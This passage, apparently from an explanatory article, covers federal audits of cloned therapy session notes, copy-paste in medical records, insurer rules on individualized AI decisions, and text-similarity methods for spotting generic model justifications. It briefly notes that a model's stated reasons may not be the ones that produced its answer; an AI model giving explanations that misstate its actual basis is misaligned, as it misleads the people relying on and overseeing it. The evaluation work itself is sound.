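Wisconsin has since done part of that work. According to OIG's follow-up page, OIG closed as implemented on April 14, 2026 its recommendation that the state require notes to record how staff resolved a problem or changed the plan. The refund was still outstanding, as was the broader guidance on what session notes need to include, with the next update due in October 2026.

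The new requirement should make notes easier to check, but it could also produce new stock phrases. A clinic could add "Adjusted protocol to improve outcomes" to every note. A reviewer would have to ask what the supervisor changed and whether the change appears in the child's later sessions.

### Maine and Colorado

The HHS Office of Inspector General published two similar audits in early 2026, each using a sample of 100 enrollee-months. *Maine’s FFS Medicaid Payments for Rehabilitative and Community Support Services* covers services for children with autism in 2023, including behavior analysis. *Colorado Made at Least $77.8 Million in Improper Fee-for-Service Medicaid Payments* covers behavior analysis in 2022 and 2023.

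| Finding, in enrollee-months | Wisconsin | Maine | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical notes on multiple days | 7 | 5 | "many" with template or cloned text, no count |
| Services not fully described, or potentially not | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Notes did not support the protocol-modification code | 75 of the 95 that included it | not reported | 72 |

The 96 enrollee-months in Colorado are all those for which OIG reviewed session notes. In both states, OIG repeated its caveat that the rules did not specify how detailed a note should be.

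One of the Maine notes is a clear example of generic writing. The worker wrote that the child "had a pretty good day", mentioned a behavior, and wrote "I used strategies in the plan", adding that they had succeeded. According to the note, the child spent the rest of the time working on goals in his plan. The note doesn't identify the behavior, the strategies or the goals. Every child in the program should have a plan with strategies and goals, so the same sentences would fit nearly all of them.

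Another Maine worker wrote a much more specific note that still failed. The worker reported having "observed and supported" a child at lunch and helped him cut his pizza and use his utensils, but did not specify which of the child's goals this help addressed, and wrote about using gestures and praise "in the future". The pizza detail makes the note distinctive without showing that any therapy took place. Similarly, mentioning Mr. Brown's old job as a bus driver would make a justification distinctive without supporting a prescription.

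Detail can even count against a claim. In Maine, one child's notes listed 15 breaks, two lunches and three snacks between 9:00 and 3:15, but the provider had billed for the whole period.

In Colorado, OIG found some notes with the wrong child's name, the wrong therapist's name or the wrong date. At one facility, a behavior analyst's notes for two days in April 2022 were identical, and both gave the date of service as February 28. At another, the analyst routinely wrote that a child had engaged with peers, even when the session was in the child's home and no peers were recorded as present. These errors are stronger evidence of careless reuse than similar wording would be, because the text is wrong for the session it describes.

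Colorado disputed the recommendation to refund $42.6 million. Among other objections, it said it could not validate the sample or judge whether some documentation faults invalidated a payment. OIG kept its findings. The dispute is mainly about how much the state owes and does not change what the notes contained.

### The signs that auditors use

The audits and federal guidance suggest five signs that a note may not describe its own visit.

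- Repeated quantities. Counts of behavior and durations normally vary from day to day, so an exact repeat is more suspicious than a repeated phrase.
- Contradictions. A note may conflict with the claim, with another record or with itself, as when a child plays with peers who were not there.
- Missing required content. The reviewer looks for particular items, such as the goals of the session or the change to a treatment plan.
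- Excess documentation. A long record may include examinations that nobody performed, or facts with no bearing on the visit.
- System logs. The time of a signature or an edit may not fit the account in the note.

Auditors found from logs that some providers had signed notes before they could know how the session would finish, which the text of the notes could not have shown. In 53 of Wisconsin's enrollee-months, providers signed session notes more than eight minutes before the session was due to end. A Colorado provider signed one note an hour and 44 minutes before the end.

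CMS's *Detecting and Responding to Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* recommends several tools for finding such signs. Plagiarism software like that used by universities can search for identical text within one patient's record and across patients. Record systems can display pasted text in a distinct color. Other software can look for doctors whose billing differs sharply from that of similar doctors. For small practices, CMS suggests that a billing clerk and a medically trained colleague read a set number of randomly selected claims and records every week. The colleague should not review any record they helped write.

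Most of these methods would miss the score-only text in Mr. Brown's chart. Its only number, the stroke score of 4, is correct. The text isn't padded and doesn't contradict the record, and a log would show nothing odd if his doctor had typed it that morning. Plagiarism software would find it only if the same wording appeared in another chart. A check for required content would catch it if the list for patients starting an anticoagulant included recent bleeding.

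The same check would wrongly accept the passing-mention text, which includes the bleed but doesn't use it. Excess documentation creates this problem on a larger scale, because a template that prints every diagnosis, drug and test result will include nearly any fact a reviewer could require, whether or not the doctor considered it.

### Notes written by AI

Many clinics now use AI "scribes", which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the doctor to review. The share of clinicians using AI for documentation or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). In one study, scribes cut the time clinicians spent on documentation by 20%, or two minutes per appointment.

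There is much less evidence about the quality of the notes. GAO warns that few independent studies have examined the scribes' accuracy. It also says scribes could raise spending if they record more diagnoses and services than a doctor would have. Some of the extra detail could be legitimate, because doctors forget to record things, and some could be a new form of overdocumentation, but GAO gives no figures to separate the two.

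Concern about cloned AI notes therefore rests mostly on an analogy with text that people copied. Powell predicted that auditors will treat polished generic notes like copied ones but gave no data, and GAO does not report how often scribes produce such notes. The three autism audits don't provide this evidence either, since they cover care from 2021 to 2023 and OIG attributes the identical notes to copying and pasting.

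Scribes could make auditing easier in one respect, because a recording of the visit is independent evidence of what happened, which the autism auditors lacked. A reviewer could check whether each statement in the note came from the conversation, and whether the note left out something the patient said. But GAO points out that some tools do not keep recordings or transcripts. Without them, the reviewer has only the note, and a fluent note gives less reason for doubt than one with the wrong child's name.

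### Rules that require individual reasons

Insurers also have to justify their decisions, and many use algorithms to help decide which care to cover. Regulators have begun to require that these decisions depend on the individual patient.

The main federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. CMS issued the rule in April 2023, and it has applied to coverage since January 2024. Plans must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. CMS explained in February 2024 that plans may use an algorithm to help make these decisions, but that a decision based on a larger set of data instead of the patient's own circumstances would break the rule. For example, a plan can use software to predict how long a patient will need a nursing facility, but it can't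 end coverage based on that prediction alone.

CMS later proposed rules specifically about AI in these plans but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025. The plans' use of AI is therefore still limited mainly by the general requirement to consider the individual patient.

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on January 1, 2025, is more explicit about AI. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must base its determination on the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and can't rely solely on data about a group. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

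Both rules mainly govern what goes into a decision, and the written explanation may not reflect it. A reviewer could read a patient's whole record and still send a stock letter, or software could ignore the record and produce a letter full of personal details. California law also requires plans to give the clinical reasons for a denial, which at least provides something to check.

Suppose Mr. Brown's insurer refuses to pay for apixaban and writes, "Rivaroxaban prevents strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation and is on our list of covered drugs. Apixaban is therefore not medically necessary." The insurer could send the same letter to Mr. Adams. The letter doesn't mention that Mr. Brown bled while taking rivaroxaban, which is the main reason his doctor chose a different drug, so he can't tell whether anyone considered it. An auditor with his record could find this fault without comparing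 the letter with any other.

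## Does repeated text show that nobody considered the case?

The insurer's stock letter is a poor answer to Mr. Brown because it leaves out his bleed. The same letter might be a reasonable answer to Mr. Adams, who has never bled, so reuse alone can't be the fault. Critics of copied notes often take repetition as a sign that nobody thought about the patient, and they can point to some striking cases. But there is little evidence on how often copying harms patients, and some notes have improved after doctors adopted a shared template.

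### Copied text that nobody checked

Some copied sentences contain errors that a careful reader would have caught. Tsou and colleagues describe a comatose patient whose doctors copied "postoperative day 2" into the progress notes every day for five and a half weeks. Another physician then told the family that the patient had only just had surgery, and never regained their trust. In *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reports on a 56-year-old man whose record had listed a cesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years before a doctor new to the practice noticed.

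In a survey of 143 dermatology residents that ECRI summarizes, 83% said they had copied an earlier author's account of a patient's medical, family or social history without confirming it with the patient. This is fairly direct evidence of inattention, though it concerns background history rather than the assessment and plan.

Repetition can hide new information as well as preserve old mistakes. Researchers watched and interviewed surgical staff for *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*. One observer asked a resident whether the note recorded the removal of a patient's feeding tube. It did, but the resident had to scroll down to find it. Steinkamp and colleagues calculate that a doctor at Penn who sees ten patients with records of median length has about 85 single-spaced pages to review.

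Many clinicians think copying weakens reasoning too. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. All of them said copying can add errors to notes, and some worried that it keeps trainees from learning to decide what matters. A doctor who answered the survey in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives on the usability of the hospital electronic medical record* complained of copying "replacing documentation of clinical reasoning". These are opinions, and the last is about what doctors write down, which may not reflect how they think.

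### How often does copying harm patients?

Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications and found only two studies that related copying to clinical outcomes.

In the first, Singh and colleagues searched 212,165 primary care visits over one year for those that led to an unplanned return or hospital stay within 14 days. Physicians read these records and found 190 diagnostic errors, cases where the information available at the visit pointed to the right diagnosis or to a test the doctor should have ordered. In 7.4% of the errors, the doctor had pasted earlier notes into the progress note. Copying mistakes contributed to about a third of those, or five cases (2.6% of all the errors).

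Singh's group gave no details of the five mistakes or of any harm that followed. They found that failure to review earlier documentation contributed to 15.3% of the errors, nearly six times as many as copying from old notes did.

The other study, by Turchin, examined advice to patients with diabetes. When doctors recorded the advice in new words, each additional counseling session per month was associated with patients reaching their target blood sugar level at 4.35 times the rate. Copied statements had no such association. This is the best evidence for the critics because it links repeated wording to patients' blood sugar control, which is outside the text. A natural explanation is that some of the copied sentences recorded conversations that never took place. But the study was observational, and doctors who write a new sentence each time may also give better advice or have more motivated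 patients.

The remaining evidence of clinical harm in the review came from case reports. One doctor copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years for a man with possible heart disease, who then died of a heart attack. Another doctor wrote that a feverish infant had no exposure to tuberculosis, although the infant had recently traveled to a country where the disease is common. Later notes repeated this for two weeks, until the infant was found to have tuberculous meningitis, which caused lasting damage. In both cases the first note was already wrong. Copying may have kept anyone from reconsidering it, but retyping the same mistake would have done as much harm.

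Tsou's group also examined 12 safety reports that health care providers had filed between 2013 and 2015. They found hazards, such as test results pasted into the wrong patient's chart, but no serious injuries. They concluded that direct evidence of risk to patients was "sparse".

Later studies have produced more evidence about errors than about harm. Grattan and colleagues found errors in the copied text of 86% of intensive care notes, but they did not study whether any of these errors affected care, and they had no error rate for typed text to compare with. They cite earlier studies that link heavy duplication to readmissions and hospital-acquired infections, but this link could arise because the sickest patients stay longest and so have the most text to copy. They also cite evidence that readmissions fell after a ban on copying, although they don't regard bans as a lasting solution. That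 evidence is more persuasive than a correlation, but other changes over the same period could have contributed.

So copying clearly spreads errors, and it has occasionally contributed to serious harm. Nobody has a good estimate of how often.

### Why a careful doctor might copy

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that duplication is a rational response to badly designed record systems. These systems require a new document for every encounter and a separate one for each author. But much of what a doctor needs to know, such as the course of a chronic illness, stays true from one visit to the next. Busy colleagues may never see this information if it stays in an old note, so the doctor copies it into the new one.

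The alternative is what Steinkamp and colleagues call information scatter. They measure it as the number of notes a clinician would have to read to find 500 words of new text:

scatter = 500 ÷ average number of new words per note

Telephone notes contain an average of 42 new words, so a reader needs about 12 of them to get 500 new words. The paper rounds this to "approximately 10". Admission notes average 798 new words, so about 0.63 of a note is enough. Telephone notes have little duplication but a lot of scatter. Daily progress notes have less scatter but much more duplication, because each one repeats most of what the reader needs. Notes on operations have little of either, since they describe one event at length and rarely need updating.

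A weakness of the measure is that it counts new words whether or not they are useful and ignores the copied text around them. A progress note with 500 new words scores 1 even if the reader has to find them among 5,000 copied ones.

Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a ban on duplication would make scatter worse unless hospitals also changed how records work. They did not test a ban, but Singh's finding about unread notes somewhat supports their concern. They prefer a shared document that doctors edit in place, with a version history. There, a paragraph that stayed correct for a month would appear once and add nothing to the duplicate count, even though doctors would have given it the same amount of thought as before.

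Their evidence that copying is rational is mostly that nearly everyone does it. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because a bad habit can also be universal. ECRI summarizes three older studies at Veterans Affairs hospitals that looked more closely at what people copied. Weir's group found that authors had substantially changed 89% of copied notes. Hammond's group rated the risk of each instance of copying and judged only 2.4% misleading enough to endanger a patient.

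The third study is less reassuring. Thielke and colleagues looked for copied examinations, which are hard to defend because an examination is supposed to report what the doctor found that day. They found 1,112 copied examinations outside discharge summaries, and 55% of these came from another author or from a note at least six months old. 4.2% of authors did more than 80% of the copying. For examinations, the problem did seem to be a small number of people behaving badly. An old family history may have the same duplication score as an old examination, but only the examination is good evidence of neglect.

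Some of the clinicians whom Corby and colleagues interviewed also said that specialties that had to document detailed thinking copied more than those with highly structured notes, which runs against the critics' view. This comes from a few volunteers at one institution, but it makes sense, because a complicated argument takes a long time to write and its author has good reason to keep it while it still holds.

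Other repetition comes from billing rules. A surgeon in the study of surgical staff designed a progress note template to meet every requirement, including a separate skin examination that the surgeon considered arbitrary. A reader can tell little from the repeated lines in those notes about how much thought went into the rest.

### Templates that made notes better

*A Prescription for Note Bloat* (Kahn, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) found that notes at four teaching hospitals got better when doctors used more standard wording, which suggests that such wording doesn't show a lack of thought. The researchers gave interns, who are in their first year after medical school, a lecture on good notes and offered them a new template. Faculty members then graded 200 notes from before the change and 199 from after it.

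Scores rose on all nine items of a standard rating form, including whether the note reflected the author's understanding of the patient (from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5). The share of notes that reported only the relevant test results rose from 29% to 63%. Notes also became about a quarter shorter.

The design of the template helps to explain this. It brought in little data automatically and used prompts such as "I have reviewed all the labs from today. Pertinent labs include…". These 11 words are the same in every note, and the first sentence doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the labs. But the intern has to finish the second sentence, and doing that sensibly requires deciding which results matter for this patient. A program that looks for ten-word matches would mark the prompt as duplicate every day and miss the fresh judgment needed to complete it.

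The study doesn't establish how much the template helped. The graders were involved in the project, knew which notes were new and often disagreed with one another. The new notes also came from later in the year, when interns had more experience. At the University of Iowa, 79% of the new notes used the template, but none of the nine scores improved. Notes with the template scored higher than notes without it from the same months, but interns chose whether to use it, and the better writers may have been more willing to. Still, the results make it hard to believe that templates damage notes in general.

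Two other projects suggest the same thing, but with weaker measures of quality. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* reports that compliance with seven key documentation points rose from 35% to 81% after staff in a newborn intensive care unit introduced a standard template with audits and feedback. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes templates at NYU Langone that show test results beside the note instead of inserting them. Progress notes became about 45% shorter, but nobody measured whether they got better. The hospital had already disabled copy-forward for inpatients, so its notes had grown long without copy-forward.

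There is less evidence on copying itself. ECRI cites a study of 195 surgical discharge summaries in which those with copied text were harder to read but no lower in overall quality. Only about 16 of the summaries (8%) contained copied text, so the study could easily have missed a difference in quality. Rule and colleagues, who measured the growth of redundancy in Oregon, do not consider longer and more repetitive notes harmful in themselves, and care more about whether the notes still serve their purpose.

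Less repetition does not prove quality either. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency department notes that doctors wrote with AI assistance contained less copied-forward text. The researchers suggest that such notes may be more specific to the visit, but warn against treating this as proof of quality. They did not check the notes for errors, omissions or invented content.

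### When the reasons ought to be the same

If two cases are alike in every relevant respect, they deserve the same decision for the same reasons, so an author who applies a rule consistently will produce a lot of similar text. This applies to justifications of any kind.

Repeated text is suspicious only when the cases differ in a way that the reasons should address. Suppose a conference limits papers to ten pages, not counting appendices, and rejects two 12-page papers with the sentence "This paper exceeds the page limit." If neither paper has an appendix, the organizers have no need to word the rejections differently. But if the last two pages of one paper are an appendix, the sentence is wrong for that paper and suggests that nobody looked at it.

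When cases are alike, varied explanations can be a bad sign. If a model recommended an anticoagulant to two men with identical records, but said the stroke score decided it for one and age alone decided it for the other, at least one explanation would need correcting. It would be harmless to word the same reason differently, but giving different reasons would suggest that the model was not applying a consistent standard.

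How much a repeated text should count against its author depends on how likely a careful author would have been to write it. Imagine 100 justifications for anticoagulants, 20 by careless doctors who never open the record and always paste the score-only text. The other 80 are by careful doctors. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If the patients have never bled, like Mr. Adams, careful doctors might also use the score-only text 90% of the time, or in 72 cases. The text then appears 92 times, and 20 of those, or 22%, are careless. A reader would have put the chance of carelessness at 20% before seeing the text, so the repetition is almost no evidence of carelessness. If the patients have all bled recently, like Mr. Brown, careful doctors might use the text only 5% of the time, or in four cases. It then appears 24 times, and 20 of those, or 83%, are careless. Careless doctors repeat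 the same wording equally often in both groups, so the difference between 22% and 83% comes only from the patients.

This calculation requires someone to decide which differences are relevant. Mr. Brown's recent bleed is clearly relevant, but doctors might disagree about a minor bleed 15 years ago, and therefore about whether a note that left it out was generic.

If a language model writes the same reasons for Mr. Adams and Mr. Brown, that is good evidence that its justification is poor. It is weaker evidence that the bleed had no effect on its answer, because the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

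### False alarms and misses

A measure of repetition uses only the texts, so it makes mistakes in both directions. One mistake is to flag legitimate repetition. ECRI describes a study by Shah and colleagues of 388 requests for X-rays and other scans at a children's hospital. The researchers called a patient's clinical history "cloned" if it appeared unchanged on request forms for three days in a row, and found 27 such histories, mostly from the newborn intensive care unit. After checking the charts, they judged 11 of the 27 to be inappropriate, so treating every repeat as careless would have been wrong for the other 16. If a premature baby is still on a ventilator on the third day and needs another X-ray to check the position of the breathing tube, the accurate history is the same as on the first day.

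The opposite mistake is to miss a point that the author has repeated in different words. Steinkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their program finds only exact duplicates and so probably underestimates repetition. Suppose a model reviews two papers submitted to a conference. It writes of the first, "The evaluation would benefit from stronger baselines and a broader range of datasets," and of the second, "Readers need to see more competing methods, tested on additional benchmarks." A word-matching program would score these sentences as completely different because they have no words in common. But both make the same complaint, which would fit many papers and would be unwarranted if the second paper already compared 12 methods on nine datasets.

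## What can text similarity reveal about a set of model justifications?

Most measures of copying in medical records stay within one patient's notes, but an evaluator looking for generic reasoning in a model's output has to compare justifications for different cases. The usual summary is an average over all pairs:

cross-case similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

A set of N justifications has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 justifications have 4,950. The average similarity across pairs can be low even when a few texts are identical, so each justification's similarity to its closest match is also worth recording.

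The result depends heavily on the similarity measure, because one that only matches words would miss a reworded complaint like the one in the two conference reviews.

### Four ways to compare texts

Counting shared word sequences is closest to the searches for copied notes. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares many such measures and offers free software for them, gives this formula for how much one text repeats the others:

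self-repetition = log(1 + N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ)

Here k is the number of four-word sequences in the text, and each N is the number of other texts that contain one of those sequences. A 23-word justification has 20 of them. If each appears in 49 other justifications, the sum is 980 and the score is 6.9 (with natural logarithms). If none appears elsewhere, the score is 0. Another common measure, Self-BLEU, applies a machine translation score, using one text as the reference and counting how many of another text's short word sequences appear in it.

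File compression finds the same kind of repetition faster. The evaluator joins all the justifications into one file and runs a program such as gzip, which stores a repeated string once and then points back to it.

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

A higher compression ratio means more repetition, but a model that repeats itself within each justification can get a high ratio even if no two justifications are alike. Gzip also searches for matches only in the previous 32,000 characters or so, so it can miss identical texts that are far apart in a large file.

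*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) looks for repeated grammar. Software labels each word with its part of speech, and a template is a sequence of four to eight labels that recurs often in the collection. "The high score justifies an early start" and "The recent ulcer demands a careful delay" share only the word "the", but both fit the template article-adjective-noun-verb-article-adjective-noun. The two sentences give opposite advice for different reasons, so a shared template is better evidence of habitual phrasing than of generic reasoning.

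The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Among summaries of movie reviews, Shaib and colleagues found six-word templates in 95% of the models' texts and 38% of the human ones. For reviews of medical evidence, the rates were 88% for models and 83% for people, because people also write those to a formula. The models are now old, but the contrast between the two tasks is still a good reason to compare a model with people doing the same task.

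The fourth method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts have a similarity close to 0. Embeddings can capture the relation between "heart" and "cardiac", so two reworded versions of the score-only argument for Mr. Brown should have a high similarity. But the score-only and bleed-based texts will probably also have a high similarity, since both are about anticoagulants, strokes and bleeding.

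| What two justifications share | Word sequences | Compression | Templates | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | high | high | high | high |
| Sentence patterns, with different words | low | low | high | depends on the topic |
| The argument, in different words and patterns | low | low | low | high |
| Only the topic | low | low | low | often high |

None of the four gives a high score to a shared argument and a low score to a shared topic.

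Length complicates most of these measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares news summaries written by six models with summaries written by journalists. StableLM's summaries had the highest compression ratio, which indicates more repetition, at 2.72 against 2.28 for the journalists, but they were more than twice as long. When the researchers cut every summary to the same length, compression and Self-BLEU still showed less variety in the models' texts. A score based on embeddings from the language model BERT hardly differed between people and models at any length.

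### Generic chatbot replies and rare words

Generic text was a known problem in chatbots well before ChatGPT. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, noted that neural chatbots tended to give safe replies such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. They blamed the training objective, which favored replies that were likely given the message, because a safe reply is fairly likely after almost any message.

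Li's group proposed an objective based on mutual information, which measures how much the message and the reply depend on each other. For one message and one reply, it compares two probabilities:

log(probability of the reply given the message ÷ probability of the reply overall)

If "I don't know" has a 5% chance of following any message, its chance after a particular message equals its chance overall, so its score is 0. "It's half past four" might have a 2% chance after a question about the time but only a 0.001% chance overall, so it scores much higher despite being the less likely reply. (These percentages are invented.) *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that it is hard to guess the question from "I don't know" because that reply can answer any question. Pairing justifications with the wrong cases relies on the same idea.

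Other researchers looked for rare words. *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity* (2016) scores a reply by averaging the inverse document frequency (IDF) of its words:

IDF of a word = log(number of texts ÷ number of texts that contain the word)

*MT-PingEval* (2026) traces a closely related weighting to a 1972 paper by Jones on searching documents. *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (2021) uses a normalized version of inverse document frequency (IDF) as one of seven attributes for filtering chatbot training data.

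Rarity is a poor measure of whether a detail matters. Suppose "stroke" appears in all of 1,000 justifications for anticoagulants, "ulcer" in 100 and "bus" in one. Their IDF values are 0, 2.3 and 6.9, so mentioning Mr. Brown's old job as a bus driver would count three times as much as mentioning his ulcer. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026) treats rare words as one cue to detail and cautions that "rarity alone is not specificity".

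### How alike are the outputs of recent models?

The most relevant recent measurements come from feedback on student essays. Such feedback, like a justification, should depend on the case. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) collected 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on 448 essays. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, comment on essays from the same assignments, and discarded comments that were unclear, inaccurate or irrelevant.

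They then compared comments within each assignment, before and after masking. To mask a comment, a small model replaced suggested rewrites, suggested additions and quotations from the essay with labels. After masking, a comment that corrects the spelling of "assistance" looks the same as one that corrects "necessary".

| Average embedding similarity | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
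| Teachers | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.369 | 0.409 |

Masking hardly changed the teachers' similarity score but raised both models' scores, so the masked text accounted for more of the models' apparent variety than of the teachers'. Across all six models, similarity was 27% to 50% higher than the teachers' before masking and 48% to 59% higher after.

The advice in the models' comments was also more alike. Of those comments, 73% recommended a mechanical fix, compared with 48% of the teachers' comments. This is fairly strong evidence that the models drew on a narrower range of advice. The size of the similarity gap is less certain, because 61 people wrote the teachers' comments, and people word the same advice differently.

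A better-known paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reports that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time", but it uses a weaker baseline. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had an embedding similarity above 0.8. The paper compared this with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 0.11. Almost any two answers to the same question would be more similar than that.

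Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. The 0.7 figure won't carry over to justifications for different patients, because the prompts differ. But a similarity of 0.75 among recommendations for anticoagulants is not remarkable on its own.

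Variety in a set of texts can be as misleading as similarity, because texts may vary for reasons unrelated to the case. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country and occupation, and had each persona introduce itself three times. MiniMax-M2-Her wrote the most complex introductions by their measure, but only 17% of the variation in its linguistic features came from differences between personas. The rest was variation among introductions by the same persona. Differences between personas accounted for 51% of the variation for Qwen3-4B, even though its introductions followed rigid templates.

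The same check would work for justifications. The evaluator would have the model write several for each case. If two justifications about Mr. Brown differ as much as one about him and one about Mr. Adams, the variation between the cases is just noise.

Automatic scores also probably don't capture what readers dislike about generic text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. Seven mentioned repetition and two templates, but nine mentioned relevance. When professional editors marked up articles and answers, standard text measures failed to capture their judgments of relevance and coherence. The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop overall.

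### Physicians and models on the same psychiatric cases

*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* collects some clinicians' complaints about AI-written notes, including that they "look similar". These are opinions, but *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* has measurements.

The researchers prepared two short outpatient cases, one of depression and one of schizophrenia. GPT-4o helped to draft them and two physicians corrected them. Then 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists each wrote a first-visit note in Japanese for both cases, which made 118 notes. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, received the same cases and almost the same instructions, once in the role of a psychiatrist and once as an internist. (The paper counts eight model notes, but four models writing two cases in two roles should produce 16. That would bring the total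 to 134, the figure in its abstract.)

Six measures described the repetition in each note:

- the number of sentences
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- the average similarity between the note's own sentences
- the compressed size divided by the original size, which is the compression ratio above turned upside down, so a lower value means more repetition
- the number of different words per sentence
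- the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one

On all six measures, the models' notes were longer or more repetitive than the physicians'. To check whether the small number of model notes could explain this, the researchers repeatedly drew only four physician notes for comparison. The models' notes still stood out on several measures, including repeated two-word sequences. However, this check doesn't correct for note length, and a long note nearly always reuses more words than a short one.

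All six measures look within a single note, so none can show that notes for different cases are the same.

The study also compared notes with one another, but only within each case. Turning one psychiatrist's note into another's took an average of 2.41 insertions and 0.71 substitutions per word of the reference text. Between two model notes in the psychiatrist role, both averages were 0.42. The models wrote more uniformly than the psychiatrists, partly because their notes were closer in length. But notes about the same patient should have much in common. Grouping notes by an embedding-based score mixed the physicians' notes with the models', perhaps because they all used the same diagnostic terms.

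The most prominent words in each group's notes give the best hint about whether the notes stayed the same across cases. The psychiatrists' words changed from "mood" and "suicidal ideation" in the depression case to "auditory hallucination" and "risperidone", an antipsychotic drug, in the schizophrenia case. In the models' psychiatrist-style notes, "family", "mental" and "symptoms" were prominent in both cases. With two cases and so few model notes, this is only suggestive. The researchers already have the notes to test it directly, by comparing each model's depression note with its schizophrenia note and doing the same for each physician.

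### A fairer comparison

A better test of model justifications would mask the details that any template could insert, then measure how similar the remaining text is across justifications. It would compare that similarity with the similarity of the cases themselves and of experts' justifications for them.

Names and numbers should be masked before texts are compared, because the definition of a generic justification disregards them. With diagnoses masked too, the passing-mention text for Mr. Brown begins "This patient had a DIAGNOSIS NUMBER weeks ago" and continues with the standard argument. The bleed-based text remains more specific, because it still explains that doctors have treated the cause and that he should wait if the problem were continuing. Masking the treatment and the choice of drug as well would remove some of the reasoning that made the text specific. It is safest to report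 scores both with and without masks, as Tan and colleagues did.

For the similarity between cases, the evaluator can list the facts that matter to the decision before seeing any justifications, and calculate the share on which two patients agree. This number can't simply be subtracted from a text similarity, because the two scales have nothing to do with each other. It can be used to sort pairs of patients into similar and dissimilar ones. Expert justifications are on the same scale as the model's if the evaluator masks and scores them in the same way, so there subtraction makes sense:

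excess similarity = similarity of the model's justifications − similarity of the experts' justifications

Suppose a model recommends for or against anticoagulants at two clinics. The patients at Clinic A resemble Mr. Adams and have never bled. Those at Clinic B have all bled, but from different places, at different times and with different treatment. (All the figures are invented.)

| Average over pairs of patients | Clinic A | Clinic B |
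|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the cases | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Similarity of the model's justifications | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Similarity of the experts' justifications | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Excess similarity | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The problem is at Clinic B, where the experts' justifications differ from one another far more than the model's do. The model's scores alone would make Clinic A seem more worrying, but the experts repeat themselves almost as much there because the patients are alike.

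Some of the excess at Clinic B could come from the model's writing style, and sorting the pairs by case similarity helps to rule this out. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are similar patients, with an average case similarity of 0.75, and the rest are dissimilar, with an average of 0.35. The experts' justifications score 0.62 for the similar pairs and 0.30 for the dissimilar ones, a drop of 0.32. The model's justifications score 0.69 and 0.65, a drop of 0.04. A uniform style would raise both of the model's scores, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they are so close. The model seems to write much the same thing whether or not the patients have much in common.

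For the expert baseline, experts and models should get the same instructions and write to about the same length. Each expert should cover several cases, and the evaluator should compare texts by the same expert, since pooling many writers would make the experts look more varied than any one of them is. The experts' justifications also have to be good, because if the doctors at Clinic B paste the score-only text into every chart, a model that does the same will have no excess similarity.

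### The same argument in different words

Low similarity is much harder to interpret than high similarity, because a model can vary its wording without varying its reasons. When Schaeffer and colleagues added a few words to the prompt telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. A separate count of the ideas in the models' metaphors rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea did become less dominant, so the prompt had some effect on content, but much less than the embedding scores suggested.

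Training can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on the teachers' comments. Its embedding similarity fell to 0.278 after masking, close to the teachers' 0.257. But the models they trained this way relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did. Self-BLEU still showed a clear gap between the models and the teachers, while embedding similarity showed only a small one.

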